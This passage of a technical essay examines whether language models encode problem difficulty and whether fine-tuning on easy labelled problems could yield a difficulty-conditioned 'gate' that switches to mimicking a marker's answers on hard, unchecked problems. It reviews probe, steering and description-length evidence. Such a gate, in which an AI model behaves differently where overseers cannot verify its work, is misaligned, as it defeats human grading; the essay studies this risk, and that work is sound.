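Researchers fit most of these probes on problems from the whole range of difficulty. But a gate has to work above the label boundary, where there are no training examples, so it matters whether the projection onto a difficulty direction keeps rising for problems harder than those used to define it.

Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, provide the clearest case. In three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, they compared the average activation of each neuron (an individual unit inside a layer) on easier and harder problems from MATH, which has five difficulty levels. They kept the neurons that responded differently and fitted a probe to separate Level 1 from Level 5. The probe's output rose steadily across all five levels, including the three in between that it was not fitted on. It was higher still for problems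 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which are harder than those in MATH. Yoon and colleagues do not report a rank correlation or a comparison with word counts, so the examination's distinctive style may account for some of the rise.

They also used the probe to decide how many times a model should attempt each question, including questions on science and general knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, the average number of attempts fell from 40 to 8.7 with no loss of accuracy. But their method also stops as soon as more than half of the recent answers agree, which saves attempts whether or not the probe's estimate of difficulty is correct.

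Lee and colleagues' DeepMath probes transferred less well. They correctly rated the school problems in GSM8K as easy, but on 500 problems from MATH their predictions had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.47 with the published levels, at most about half the correlation on DeepMath. The average prediction still rose with each level in all three models. Correlations within single subjects were about as high as those across all subjects, so the probes were picking up more than the subject. The lower correlation on MATH may partly reflect a narrower range of difficulty.

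Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes on GSM8K to predict a model's own success, then tested them on the harder problems in MATH. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a probe fitted on MATH itself. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort, the figures were 0.66 and 0.86. A probe fitted on easy problems can carry over to harder ones, but how well varies a great deal between models.

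### Difficulty during reinforcement learning

If ordinary training erased information about difficulty from the activations, a gate would lose its input. Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether this happens during reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 8,890 MATH problems, saved a copy after every step, and fitted new probes to each copy. The model's accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% after 43 steps.

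Probes for the AMC ratings held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers. Probes for the GSM8K ratings got worse in the early and middle layers, losing up to half their correlation. After adjusting for the overall trend during training, copies of the model with better AMC probes tended to be more accurate, while copies with better GSM8K probes tended to be slightly less accurate. Lugoloobi and Russell read this as a sign that reinforcement learning strengthens the model's representation of human difficulty and overwrites its representation of difficulty derived from models.

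This evidence comes from one training run on one small model, and the copies are far from independent because each differs from the last by a single step. The two sets of ratings again come from different problems. The safer conclusion is that rewarding correct answers did not remove the model's information about human difficulty, even though the reward did not depend on that information. Other kinds of training also changed the probes' correlations only modestly. On Codeforces, models with 7 billion parameters gained up to 0.04 in correlation from extra training on code or reasoning, and most of those with 32 billion lost a few hundredths.

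### What models say when asked

Models do much worse when asked directly how hard a question is. Li and colleagues showed 21 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate the difficulty for students. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with real students' results, ranging from 0.13 for the US medical licensing examination to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Most models gave estimates that fell in a narrow range and understated how hard the questions were for students.

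Asking models to imagine a weak, average or strong student did not consistently improve their estimates, but averaging the estimates from all these prompts did, raising GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, because no single imagined student gave dependable estimates.

The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely above guessing, and the best was GPT-5's at 0.67. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports a similar result for 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems. The correlation between a model's difficulty ratings and its accuracy was −0.19, whereas good ratings would give a strongly negative correlation. The ratings did identify the hardest problems, with accuracy at 38% on the quarter that models rated hardest and about 67% on each of the two easiest quarters.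 Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem cut accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems slightly easier on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

Comparing Li and colleagues' 0.28 with the probes' 0.85 is unfair to the models' stated ratings, so the gap doesn't show that models encode far more about difficulty than they report. A researcher fits a probe on hundreds of problems with known ratings, while the models in these studies rated problems without any examples to show what the scale meant. Even word counts reach 0.73 when fitted to known ratings. The exams and the models also differ.

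Planning puzzles, in which a solver must find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, allow a closer comparison. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether proposed answers were valid and also fitted probes to predict validity. The probes were right 66% of the time and the models' own judgements 50%. Both methods were tested on the same answers, although the probes again had the benefit of labelled examples and the test concerned validity, not difficulty. Asking a model to rate difficulty is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to find out whether it could support a gate, because a probe may still be able to rank problems well from the activations of a model that gives poor ratings in conversation.

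### Problems that nobody has probed

Nearly all the direct evidence on difficulty comes from mathematics and programming contests. Difficulty may be less orderly elsewhere. When Huang and colleagues applied item response theory to models' results on the planning puzzles, a single scale of ability fitted worse than a version with two,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-b_1)}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-b_2)}}.$$

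The first ability concerns the immediate effects of actions, and the second concerns which goals are reachable. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability much more than the second. A single difficulty direction would combine these two kinds of difficulty, so a gate might need two readings, although one is enough for contest mathematics.

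The difficulty studies also cover a limited range of models, because researchers need a model's weights to read its activations, and the companies that build the strongest models do not publish theirs. The largest model in any of these studies has 72 billion parameters, and many have fewer than 10 billion. The weak trend with size gives no reason to expect that difficulty will stop being decodable in larger models, but it provides little evidence about how they represent problems much harder than those in school contests.

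None of the studies probed the difficulty of checking an answer, which is the measure that separates labelled from unlabelled problems when people grade a model's work. All of them also used problems that somebody could already mark. With the existing ratings, a researcher could get closer to the developer's position by fitting a probe only on AMC problems rated below 0.4 and testing whether it ranks the rest correctly.

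## Whether models use the difficulty they encode

A probe that correctly ranks contest problems by difficulty shows that the model's activations encode difficulty, but the model may not use this information. It may already use it, for instance to set how long it reasons. It may also not use it now but easily learn to during fine-tuning, and that possibility matters most to a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on easy labels.

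A language model can encode information without using it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Relying on shared words gave the right answer for 90% of the training pairs that this shortcut applied to. Yet probes recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy, so the model had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

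### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and everything the model computes afterwards depends on $z_1$ alone. If $z_2$ rises with difficulty, a probe with weights $w = (0, 1)$ predicts difficulty perfectly, even though changing $z_2$ would never change an answer.

A probe can also compute a property that the model never computes. Word counts alone predict difficulty fairly well, so a probe could combine the model's representations of individual words into a difficulty rating even if the model itself never does.

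Researchers who study grammar in language models met this problem early. *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics* (2023) recounts that some probes were almost as accurate on random representations as on those of a trained model. To address this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. In a control task, every word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and the researcher fits the same kind of probe to those labels. A probe that predicts the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones is probably memorising words, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of what the model encodes.

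That check adds little for difficulty, because researchers already test the probes on unseen problems, where the correlation would fall to about zero with shuffled ratings. A comparison with an untrained model would be more useful, because its activations still depend on the words of the question even though its weights are random and it has learned nothing about mathematics. The word-count baseline gives a rough idea of how well a probe might do on such a model. Neither Lugoloobi and Russell nor Lugoloobi and colleagues report this comparison.

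Experiments on image classifiers show that a network can encode information it does not use. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to classify them by colour, texture or shape, with the other two properties varying independently. Even before training, a linear probe on one layer of an AlexNet network identified colour perfectly. Training on shape or texture made colour harder to decode, but a probe could still identify it with above-chance accuracy, even though colour did not help with the task.

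Lugoloobi and Russell found that information about human difficulty survived reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They suggest that this information may be functionally important for mathematical reasoning. That is possible, but an unused feature could also have survived the training.

Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest the opposite for a more demanding feature. They gave a small network strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can detect. The other half contained a hard feature based on "exclusive or", which no weighted sum can detect. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. Probes recovered the easy feature fairly well whether or not the network relied on it, but they recovered the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did hardly better.

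A successful probe is therefore better evidence that a model uses a property when that property takes substantial computation. The part of human difficulty that word counts don't capture may be such a property. But the network learned one task from 256 examples, whereas a language model learns to predict many kinds of text and may compute difficulty for reasons unrelated to solving problems.

### Steering along the difficulty direction

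The direct way to find out whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and watch what happens. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews such interventions separately from probing. In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$z' = z + \lambda w.$$

If the next computation takes as input the sum of the activations weighted by $u$, that input changes by $\lambda u^{T}w$. In the two-activation example, $u$ is $(1, 0)$ and $w$ is $(0, 1)$, so the change is zero for any $\lambda$.

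Lugoloobi and Russell tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the small model from their reinforcement-learning run. They took $w$ from a probe for the AMC ratings, varied the coefficient from −3 (towards easy) to +3 (towards hard), and measured accuracy on MATH500, 500 test problems from MATH. Steering towards easy raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at −3, and produced shorter answers with more Python code. Steering towards hard produced longer answers and lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except for a gain on the hard ones at +1.

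The model worked longer but did worse when steered towards hard, which is not what we would expect if the direction controlled useful effort. One example suggests why. The problem asks how many positive numbers there are if they add up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216. The answer is 64, and each number must be 1.5. Without steering and at +3, the model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit. At −3, it wrote a short solution with code and answered correctly.

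Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping the model out of loops. Loops cannot be usual under every setting, since the same model solved 64.7% of MATH500 before reinforcement learning. But breaking them would both shorten answers and raise accuracy, so these two effects are not independent evidence.

Lugoloobi and Russell do not report a control with random directions, and almost any sizeable change to the activations might get a model out of a loop. Opposite coefficients had opposite effects, but this could also happen with a direction unrelated to difficulty, and there would be an even chance that the helpful side was the one labelled easy. Repeating the test with twenty random directions of the same length would show how unusual the result is. Without that control, and with only one direction tested in one model of 1.5 billion parameters, the result is weak evidence that the model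 uses difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell also caution that the effects may be specific to this model.

### How long a model reasons

The evidence that models behave differently on hard problems is clearer, though it doesn't settle the cause. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the length of GPT-OSS-20B's output on AMC problems with the human difficulty ratings. The model wrote more on problems that students find harder at all three reasoning-effort settings, and the relation strengthened as effort increased. It held even for problems well within the model's ability. The model solves most of the collection at high effort, so most of the extra writing there cannot be a sign that it is about to fail.

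A correlation between answer length and difficulty fits two explanations. The model may estimate difficulty as it reads the question and plan a long answer in advance. Or harder contest problems may take more steps, so the answer grows longer as the model works, without any estimate of difficulty.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an intervention on models that write out their reasoning before a final answer. It identifies a direction that these models set in advance. Steering further against this direction made the reasoning progressively shorter but did not affect the length of the final answer. Accuracy fell as the reasoning shrank. So these models plan their reasoning length, at least in part. The steering does not establish which features of the question that plan depends on. Human difficulty is a plausible input, but so is any other sign that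 the solution will be long.

Accuracy fell as output got shorter here, but rose in Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment. The two results are compatible if the tokens removed here were useful reasoning and those removed in their experiment were repetition.

A model can reason longer on harder problems and still follow the uniform rule. But a gate needs a similar mechanism, one that detects some property of the question before the model starts to answer and changes what the model does next.

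### Declining to answer

The best causal evidence for a gate comes from questions about named things, such as people and films. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. It found directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name as one it can recall facts about.

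Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about names it knew, and also made it invent facts about unknown names when it would otherwise have refused. Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to later attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. The directions disrupted heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question.

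In effect, the model follows a rule of recalling the fact if the name is familiar and declining otherwise. This rule has the same form as the difficulty-conditioned rule $C_t$, with familiarity in place of $d(x)$ and a refusal in place of the marker's answer, but it is benign. Familiarity is closer to model difficulty than to human difficulty because it concerns what this particular model can recall.

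The autoencoders learned their directions from the base model, before chat fine-tuning, yet those directions controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base model already had. If so, fine-tuning can make a model choose between two behaviours based on something it already encodes about a question. But training a model to refuse presumably involves examples of both behaviours, and a developer with labels only for easy problems has examples of only one.

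### Which features fine-tuning recruits

Lovering and colleagues tried to explain mistakes like BERT's with two quantities: the extractability of each feature and the amount of training evidence against the shortcut. Extractability is how easily a classifier can read a feature from a model's activations, and they measured it in bits. Suppose a sender has to transmit a list of labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The labels go out in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. If the classifier gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the total cost is

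$$\sum_i -\log_2 p_i.$$

A label predicted with 50% confidence costs one bit, and one predicted with 99% confidence costs about 0.014 bits. The total is low for a feature that the classifier learns from a few examples. (Lovering and colleagues let the classifier adjust the whole network, so their measure differs from the score of a linear probe on fixed activations.)

In their first experiment, Lovering and colleagues used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. A target feature determined each sequence's label, and a spurious feature, the presence of the number 2, occurred alongside it, so either feature alone predicted every label. The researchers then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples that contained a 2 but lacked the target feature.

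Detecting the 2 took about 400 bits. Detecting the target feature took 290 bits when that feature was the presence of the number 1, and a counterexample rate of 0.1%, or 200 sequences, was enough for a small network to learn the right rule without error. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, detecting it took about 398,000 bits. That is about twice as many as sending 200,000 labels without a classifier, because classifiers trained on the early blocks assigned high probability to wrong labels. With this target, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of its training sequences were counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues also found significant correlations of this kind with English sentences and pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2.

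Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning as well as labelled examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same relation holds for reinforcement learning. They had GPT-2 continue film reviews, and rewarded positive continuations when the prompt had a target feature and negative ones when it did not. A spurious feature again accompanied the target. The table gives the number of bits for the spurious feature divided by the number for the target, so a high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. The last column gives the share of counterexamples the model needed before it earned high reward on prompts with the spurious feature alone.

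| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

The extractability account predicts this order. The thresholds are rough because Cruz and colleagues tried only a few rates and discarded runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature.

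Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, used probes to predict a broader outcome, how well a model performs after fine-tuning. Across 25 models, predictions based on the results of three probes had errors 40% to 80% smaller than predictions based on random numbers. But 20 of the models were deliberately damaged copies of the other five, so the probes may have mostly detected the damage. Good overall performance also doesn't show which features a model relies on.

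These preferences also change with pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) studied RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, using ambiguous training sets in which a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fit every label. It reports that models learned to represent the grammatical features early in pretraining but needed far more text before they preferred to use them.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar change when the ambiguous examples are in the prompt and the weights stay fixed. On two tasks involving pairs of texts, an early GPT-3 model tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the meaning. Neither showed a clear tendency on a collection of online comments. Results for BERT or GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to which features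 a current model would follow, even if extractability still matters.

### When an easy feature beats a reliable one

A network may even favor a less reliable feature because it is easier to extract. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary digits, the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. They varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100%, and the network already favored it at 80%.

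Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how reliably a feature predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was no more reliable. They spread both features across 100 input values and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor than the core feature.

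When the two features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the larger one than the best statistical classifier would. With the shortcut scaled up 64 times, they relied on it too much even when it matched the label only 85% of the time. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear networks had little. Given pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, an image classifier also favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more reliable.

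Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for an idealised two-layer network with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product

$$a\mu,$$

where $a$ is the feature's availability and $\mu$ rises with its predictivity. The value of $\mu$ is 0 for a feature that matches the label half the time, 1.04 at 85% and 1.28 at 90%. A shortcut with 85% predictivity therefore outweighs a core feature with 90% once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the exact figure matters less than the trade-off.

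The most recent analysis concerns shortcuts that dominate because most training examples share them. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates how training changes the outputs of a very wide network. The approximation splits the labels into separate patterns $v_i$, and the network learns each at its own rate:

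$$\langle v_i, y - f \rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\langle v_i, y \rangle.$$

The left side is how much of the pattern in the labels $y$ is still missing from the outputs $f$ after time $t$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. By the time the network has learned half of one pattern, it has learned 99.9% of another whose eigenvalue is ten times larger. Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns from larger clusters have larger eigenvalues.

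The advantage can persist after training ends. Suppose the clusters lie in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster with share $\pi$ of the data then gets a weight of

$$\frac{\pi}{V + \pi},$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters. If $V$ is 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. If $V$ is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The imbalance thus depends on scatter within the clusters as well as on their size.

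This need not conflict with Hermann and colleagues' proof that linear networks have no availability bias, because they changed the scale of a feature and assumed very little scatter, whereas Lim and colleagues changed how many examples share it. The newer analysis also included a larger image classifier, ResNet-18, and found that shortcut labels aligned better with the quickly learned patterns than the true labels did. Lim and colleagues identified those shortcut labels by inspecting the classifier's own predictions, so the match they found between its predictions and the labels was partly a result of how the labels were chosen. They measured the alignment with the quickly learned patterns separately.

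### Why easy labels give difficulty little pull

In all of these training experiments, the shortcut varies with the label, so a network that detects the number 2 can lower its loss by using that information. Difficulty doesn't help in this way on easy problems, because a rating of 0.1 or 0.3 doesn't indicate whether the answer is 12 or 17.

A simple case shows what this does to training. Suppose a network adds $v d_i$ to its output on problem $i$, where $d_i$ is its reading of difficulty and $v$ is an adjustable weight. Let $e_i$ be the error on that problem. With squared error, the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $\sum_i e_i d_i$. If the network can also adjust a constant, training soon brings the sum of the errors close to zero, and the gradient becomes

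$$\sum_i e_i (d_i - \bar{d}),$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difficulty. This is large only if difficulty varies and the errors vary with it. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 have just 16% of the variance of ratings spread evenly from 0 to 1. And if the errors are unrelated to difficulty, the gradient is close to zero whatever the spread.

The formulas for shortcuts lead to the same conclusion. In Hermann and colleagues' analysis, a feature unrelated to the label has $\mu = 0$, so its product $a\mu$ is zero however available it is. In Lim and colleagues' formula, a cluster of hard problems that never appears in training has $\pi = 0$ and gets no weight. Being easy to extract gives a feature an advantage over others that predict the labels, but difficulty predicts almost nothing about the labels when the training problems are all easy and correctly labeled.

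Training may still reward some use of difficulty. A model will probably fail more problems rated 0.35 than problems rated 0.1, and detecting difficulty could help it if it then reasons for longer on the harder ones. That would reward longer reasoning, not a switch to the marker's answer. The extractability results would apply more directly if the training set also included hard problems with flawed answers, because difficulty would then help predict whether a label was correct or a marker's mistake.

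Cruz and colleagues came closer to the developer's position when they tested GPT-2 on prompts that had the target feature without the spurious one, a combination that never occurred in training. On most tasks where the target feature was hard to extract, counterexamples improved the model's behaviour on similar prompts, but not reliably on the new combination. They suggest that the model may have learned separate responses for the kinds of prompt it had seen. Labels for easy problems likewise never cover hard ones, so a model's behaviour on hard problems depends heavily on what it learned before fine-tuning. If it already had a sharp gate that switched at 0.7, problems rated below 0.4 would provide no gradient to remove it.

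## How many bits a difficulty-conditioned rule costs

Fine-tuning on correct labels for easy problems creates no pressure to add or remove a gate. When two rules fit the data equally well, people often expect a learner to favour the one that takes less to specify. On this view, the uniform rule should be favoured, because a difficulty-conditioned rule contains everything in it plus a gate and a second behaviour. The strength of that preference depends on how many bits the additions take. The number can be a few dozen or more than 16,000, depending on what the model already represents.

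### Bits relative to a shared model

The description length of a rule $r$ given a language model $M$, written $L(r \mid M)$, is the number of bits a sender needs to specify $r$ to a receiver when both have a copy of $M$. The message only has to supply the information about $r$ that $M$ lacks.

The message can be much shorter if the receiver already has the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but trained only 13 numbers, totalling 208 bits, which a fixed formula turned into changes throughout the model's weights. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training could change every weight. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance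 by writing longer solutions. Their experiment had no gate to single out hard problems, but the result makes it plausible that a few hundred bits can redirect a model's behaviour on them.

Let $z(x)$ be the activations that $M$ computes on problem $x$, $f$ the uniform rule and $g$ the second behaviour. The difficulty-conditioned rule is

$$r(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } w^{T}z(x) < t \\ g(x) & \text{if } w^{T}z(x) \ge t. \end{cases}$$

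One way to transmit $r$ is to send $f$ and then the remaining parts: the direction $w$, the threshold $t$, the alternative $g$, and instructions for joining them, such as which behaviour goes on which side of the threshold. Therefore

$$L(r \mid M) \le L(f \mid M) + L(w \mid M) + L(t) + L(g \mid M) + L(\text{join}).$$

A cleverer message might be shorter, which is why this is an upper limit. The uniform rule needs $L(f \mid M)$ bits too, so that term drops out of the comparison, however large it is. The extra cost of $r$ over $f$ is at most

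$$\Delta = L(w \mid M) + L(t) + L(g \mid M) + L(\text{join}).$$

By the same count, $r$ also takes more bits than $g$ alone. In the contest, $g$ is the marker's answer, and following it on every problem gives the evaluator simulator. If rules were chosen by length alone, the uniform rule or the evaluator simulator would win, never a rule that switches between them.

### Three prices for a difficulty direction

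The figures below are illustrative. They are round numbers that show the scale of each cost, and no experiment has measured them.

| How the sender specifies $w$ | Bits for $w$ | Total extra bits, $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Writes out 4,096 coordinates at 4 bits each | 16,384 | 16,403 |
| Sends 500 difficulty labels at 4 bits each | 2,000 | 2,019 |
| Names one of 65,536 features the model already has | 16 | 35 |

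Each total includes 4 bits to select the threshold from 16 levels, 10 bits to select the alternative from 1,024 behaviours, and 5 bits to join the parts.

Writing out the coordinates wastes bits on singling out one direction, when many directions close to $w$ would work equally well as a gate.

Sending the labels takes fewer bits than sending $w$ because the receiver can compute $w$ from them. Both parties have the 500 problems and the same fitting program, so running it on the labels gives the receiver exactly the sender's $w$. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for whole models, where the sender transmits the training labels instead of billions of weights and the receiver repeats the training. Five hundred labels is a realistic number, since Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for contest problems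 reached correlations of up to 0.88 after fitting on 400. The message would need many more bits if the receiver did not already have the problems.

The 16-bit figure assumes that the model comes with a numbered list of 65,536 features that includes difficulty. Since $65{,}536 = 2^{16}$, a 16-bit number can identify any entry. With such a list, a few labels could also identify the feature. A label with 16 possible values takes 4 bits and can at best cut the number of candidates to a sixteenth, so four well-chosen labels, or 16 bits, could pick out one feature from the list. Donoway and colleagues note more generally that a single example can remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule if it contradicts most of the candidates.

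The 10 bits for $g$ likewise assume that the model already predicts markers. Otherwise the sender has to describe the marker's habits from scratch, which could take far more bits than the gate. Even a perfect difficulty feature would not shorten that description.

### Cheap, and still improbable

To turn lengths into odds, we need a way to read a message length as a probability. Suppose no message in the code is the beginning of another, so that the receiver always knows where a message ends. The messages 0, 10 and 11 are an example. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, review, the lengths $\ell$ of such messages always satisfy Kraft's inequality,

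$$\sum 2^{-\ell} \le 1.$$

In the example the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 1$. We can therefore treat $2^{-\ell}$ as the prior probability of a rule whose message has length $\ell$, and each extra bit halves it. For the cheapest version of the difficulty-conditioned rule,

$$\frac{P(r)}{P(f)} = 2^{-35} \approx \frac{1}{34 \text{ billion}}.$$

Correct labels on easy problems don't change this ratio, because both rules predict them equally well. The gate could offset its 35 bits only by improving the fit to the training labels.

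A developer has more to worry about than one threshold and one alternative, though. There are $16 \times 1{,}024 = 2^{14}$ combinations of the two, each with the same probability, so the family as a whole has odds of

$$2^{14} \times 2^{-35} = 2^{-21} \approx \frac{1}{2 \text{ million}}$$

against the uniform rule. The 21 bits that remain are the 16 for the feature and the 5 for joining. Some members of the family contradict the easy labels, because their threshold is too low and their alternative is wrong on easy problems. Of 16 evenly spaced thresholds, nine or ten lie above the label boundary of 0.4, and counting only those adds less than one bit.

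The number of features that could serve as a gate matters more. Vocabulary and topic both predict difficulty fairly well. If 100 of the 65,536 features ranked problems well enough, the cost of the family would fall to about 14 bits, or odds of 1 in 21,000.

The rule takes few bits only in comparison with the alternatives in the table. The odds against a single 16,403-bit rule have nearly 5,000 digits. A ready-made difficulty feature removes almost all of that penalty, but the rule is still very improbable under this prior.

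Formal guarantees show how small 35 bits can look from another angle. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a prior that halves with each bit to calculate a minimum accuracy for a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. The receiver has the original model and everything else that was fixed before training, all of which costs zero bits. What remains is 3,984 numbers with five possible values each, or at most about 9,400 bits. Leaving out some small terms, the guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus

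$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}},$$

where $C$ is the number of bits in the update and $m$ the number of training problems. With their 456,285 mathematics problems and an update of 9,000 bits, another 35 bits would lower the guarantee by about 0.02 percentage points. Another 16,384 bits would lower it by about 6.

This guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. A model that followed the difficulty-conditioned rule would have nearly the same guarantee on easy problems as one that followed the uniform rule, and neither would have a guarantee on hard problems. If the developer had labelled problems from the harder range, a simpler formula with no length penalty would apply. Description length therefore matters most for hard problems without labels. For those problems, the halving prior is an assumption about how models generalise, and no theorem supports it.

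### Measuring the price of a probe

The 2,000-bit figure is crude because it counts every label in full, including the parts that the receiver could have predicted. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a more careful count, the online code. It sends the labels in blocks, and a probe trained on the labels already sent helps to encode the next block. Lovering and colleagues' extractability figures use the same method. No trained probe exists for the first block, so each of its labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible values. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to the whole data set.

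The measure was tested on ELMo, an older language model, using each word's real part of speech and, as a control task, arbitrary tags. On the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their online code took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on that layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten.

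The online code still includes bits that a gate would not need. In an invented example, a sender transmits 500 labels, each either "easy" or "hard". The first 50 take 1 bit each, the next 50 take 0.8, the next 100 take 0.6 and the last 300 take 0.5, for a total of 300 bits. A probe trained on all 500 could encode the same labels at 0.45 bits each, or 225 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the difference, here 75 bits, as the number needed to describe the probe itself. The other 225 bits encode labels that the probe gets wrong or is unsure about, which a gate does not need to reproduce.

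Yang and colleagues call this difference the regret. Donoway and colleagues use a related quantity, but they subtract the cost of encoding new examples instead of the training examples. The two measures differ when the labels are random. A large probe can memorise 500 random labels, which gives it a regret of about 500 bits, but the memorised labels don't help on new problems, so Donoway and colleagues' measure stays near zero. The regret better estimates how many bits specify a particular probe, while Donoway and colleagues' measure better estimates how many of those bits carry useful information about the property.

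The difficulty studies report correlations and similar scores, not code lengths, so they give no measured figure to replace the illustrative 2,000. A linear probe's success doesn't settle how many bits the rule needs either. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) argue that people wrongly treat "linear" as a synonym for "easy to extract". They scored each pairing of a representation and a probe by the probability it gives to the labels, averaged over the probe's possible settings. A linear probe sometimes scored lower than a small neural network, and for some grammatical tasks BERT's activations scored lower than fastText, a much simpler set of word vectors. A gate that uses vocabulary might likewise need fewer bits than one that uses a difficulty direction, though it would be less accurate.

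Fine-tuning can also change how many bits it takes to encode a feature's labels. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) used the online code to measure how easily a probe can tell whether all the words of one sentence appear in another, a well-known shortcut. The labels were evenly split, so each would take 1 bit to encode without a probe. With a probe, the average was about 0.53 bits on the original BERT, 0.31 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.20 after one form of training designed to discourage the shortcut. Yet on sentence pairs where the shortcut misleads, accuracy was 74% after that training, compared with 39% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model relied less on the feature even though the feature had become easier to decode, so a short code for a difficulty feature is weak evidence that a model will use it to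 treat hard problems differently.

### Decodable but perhaps not nameable

The 35-bit total holds only if difficulty is a single item on a list. A successful probe does not establish this, because the probe may have combined many features.

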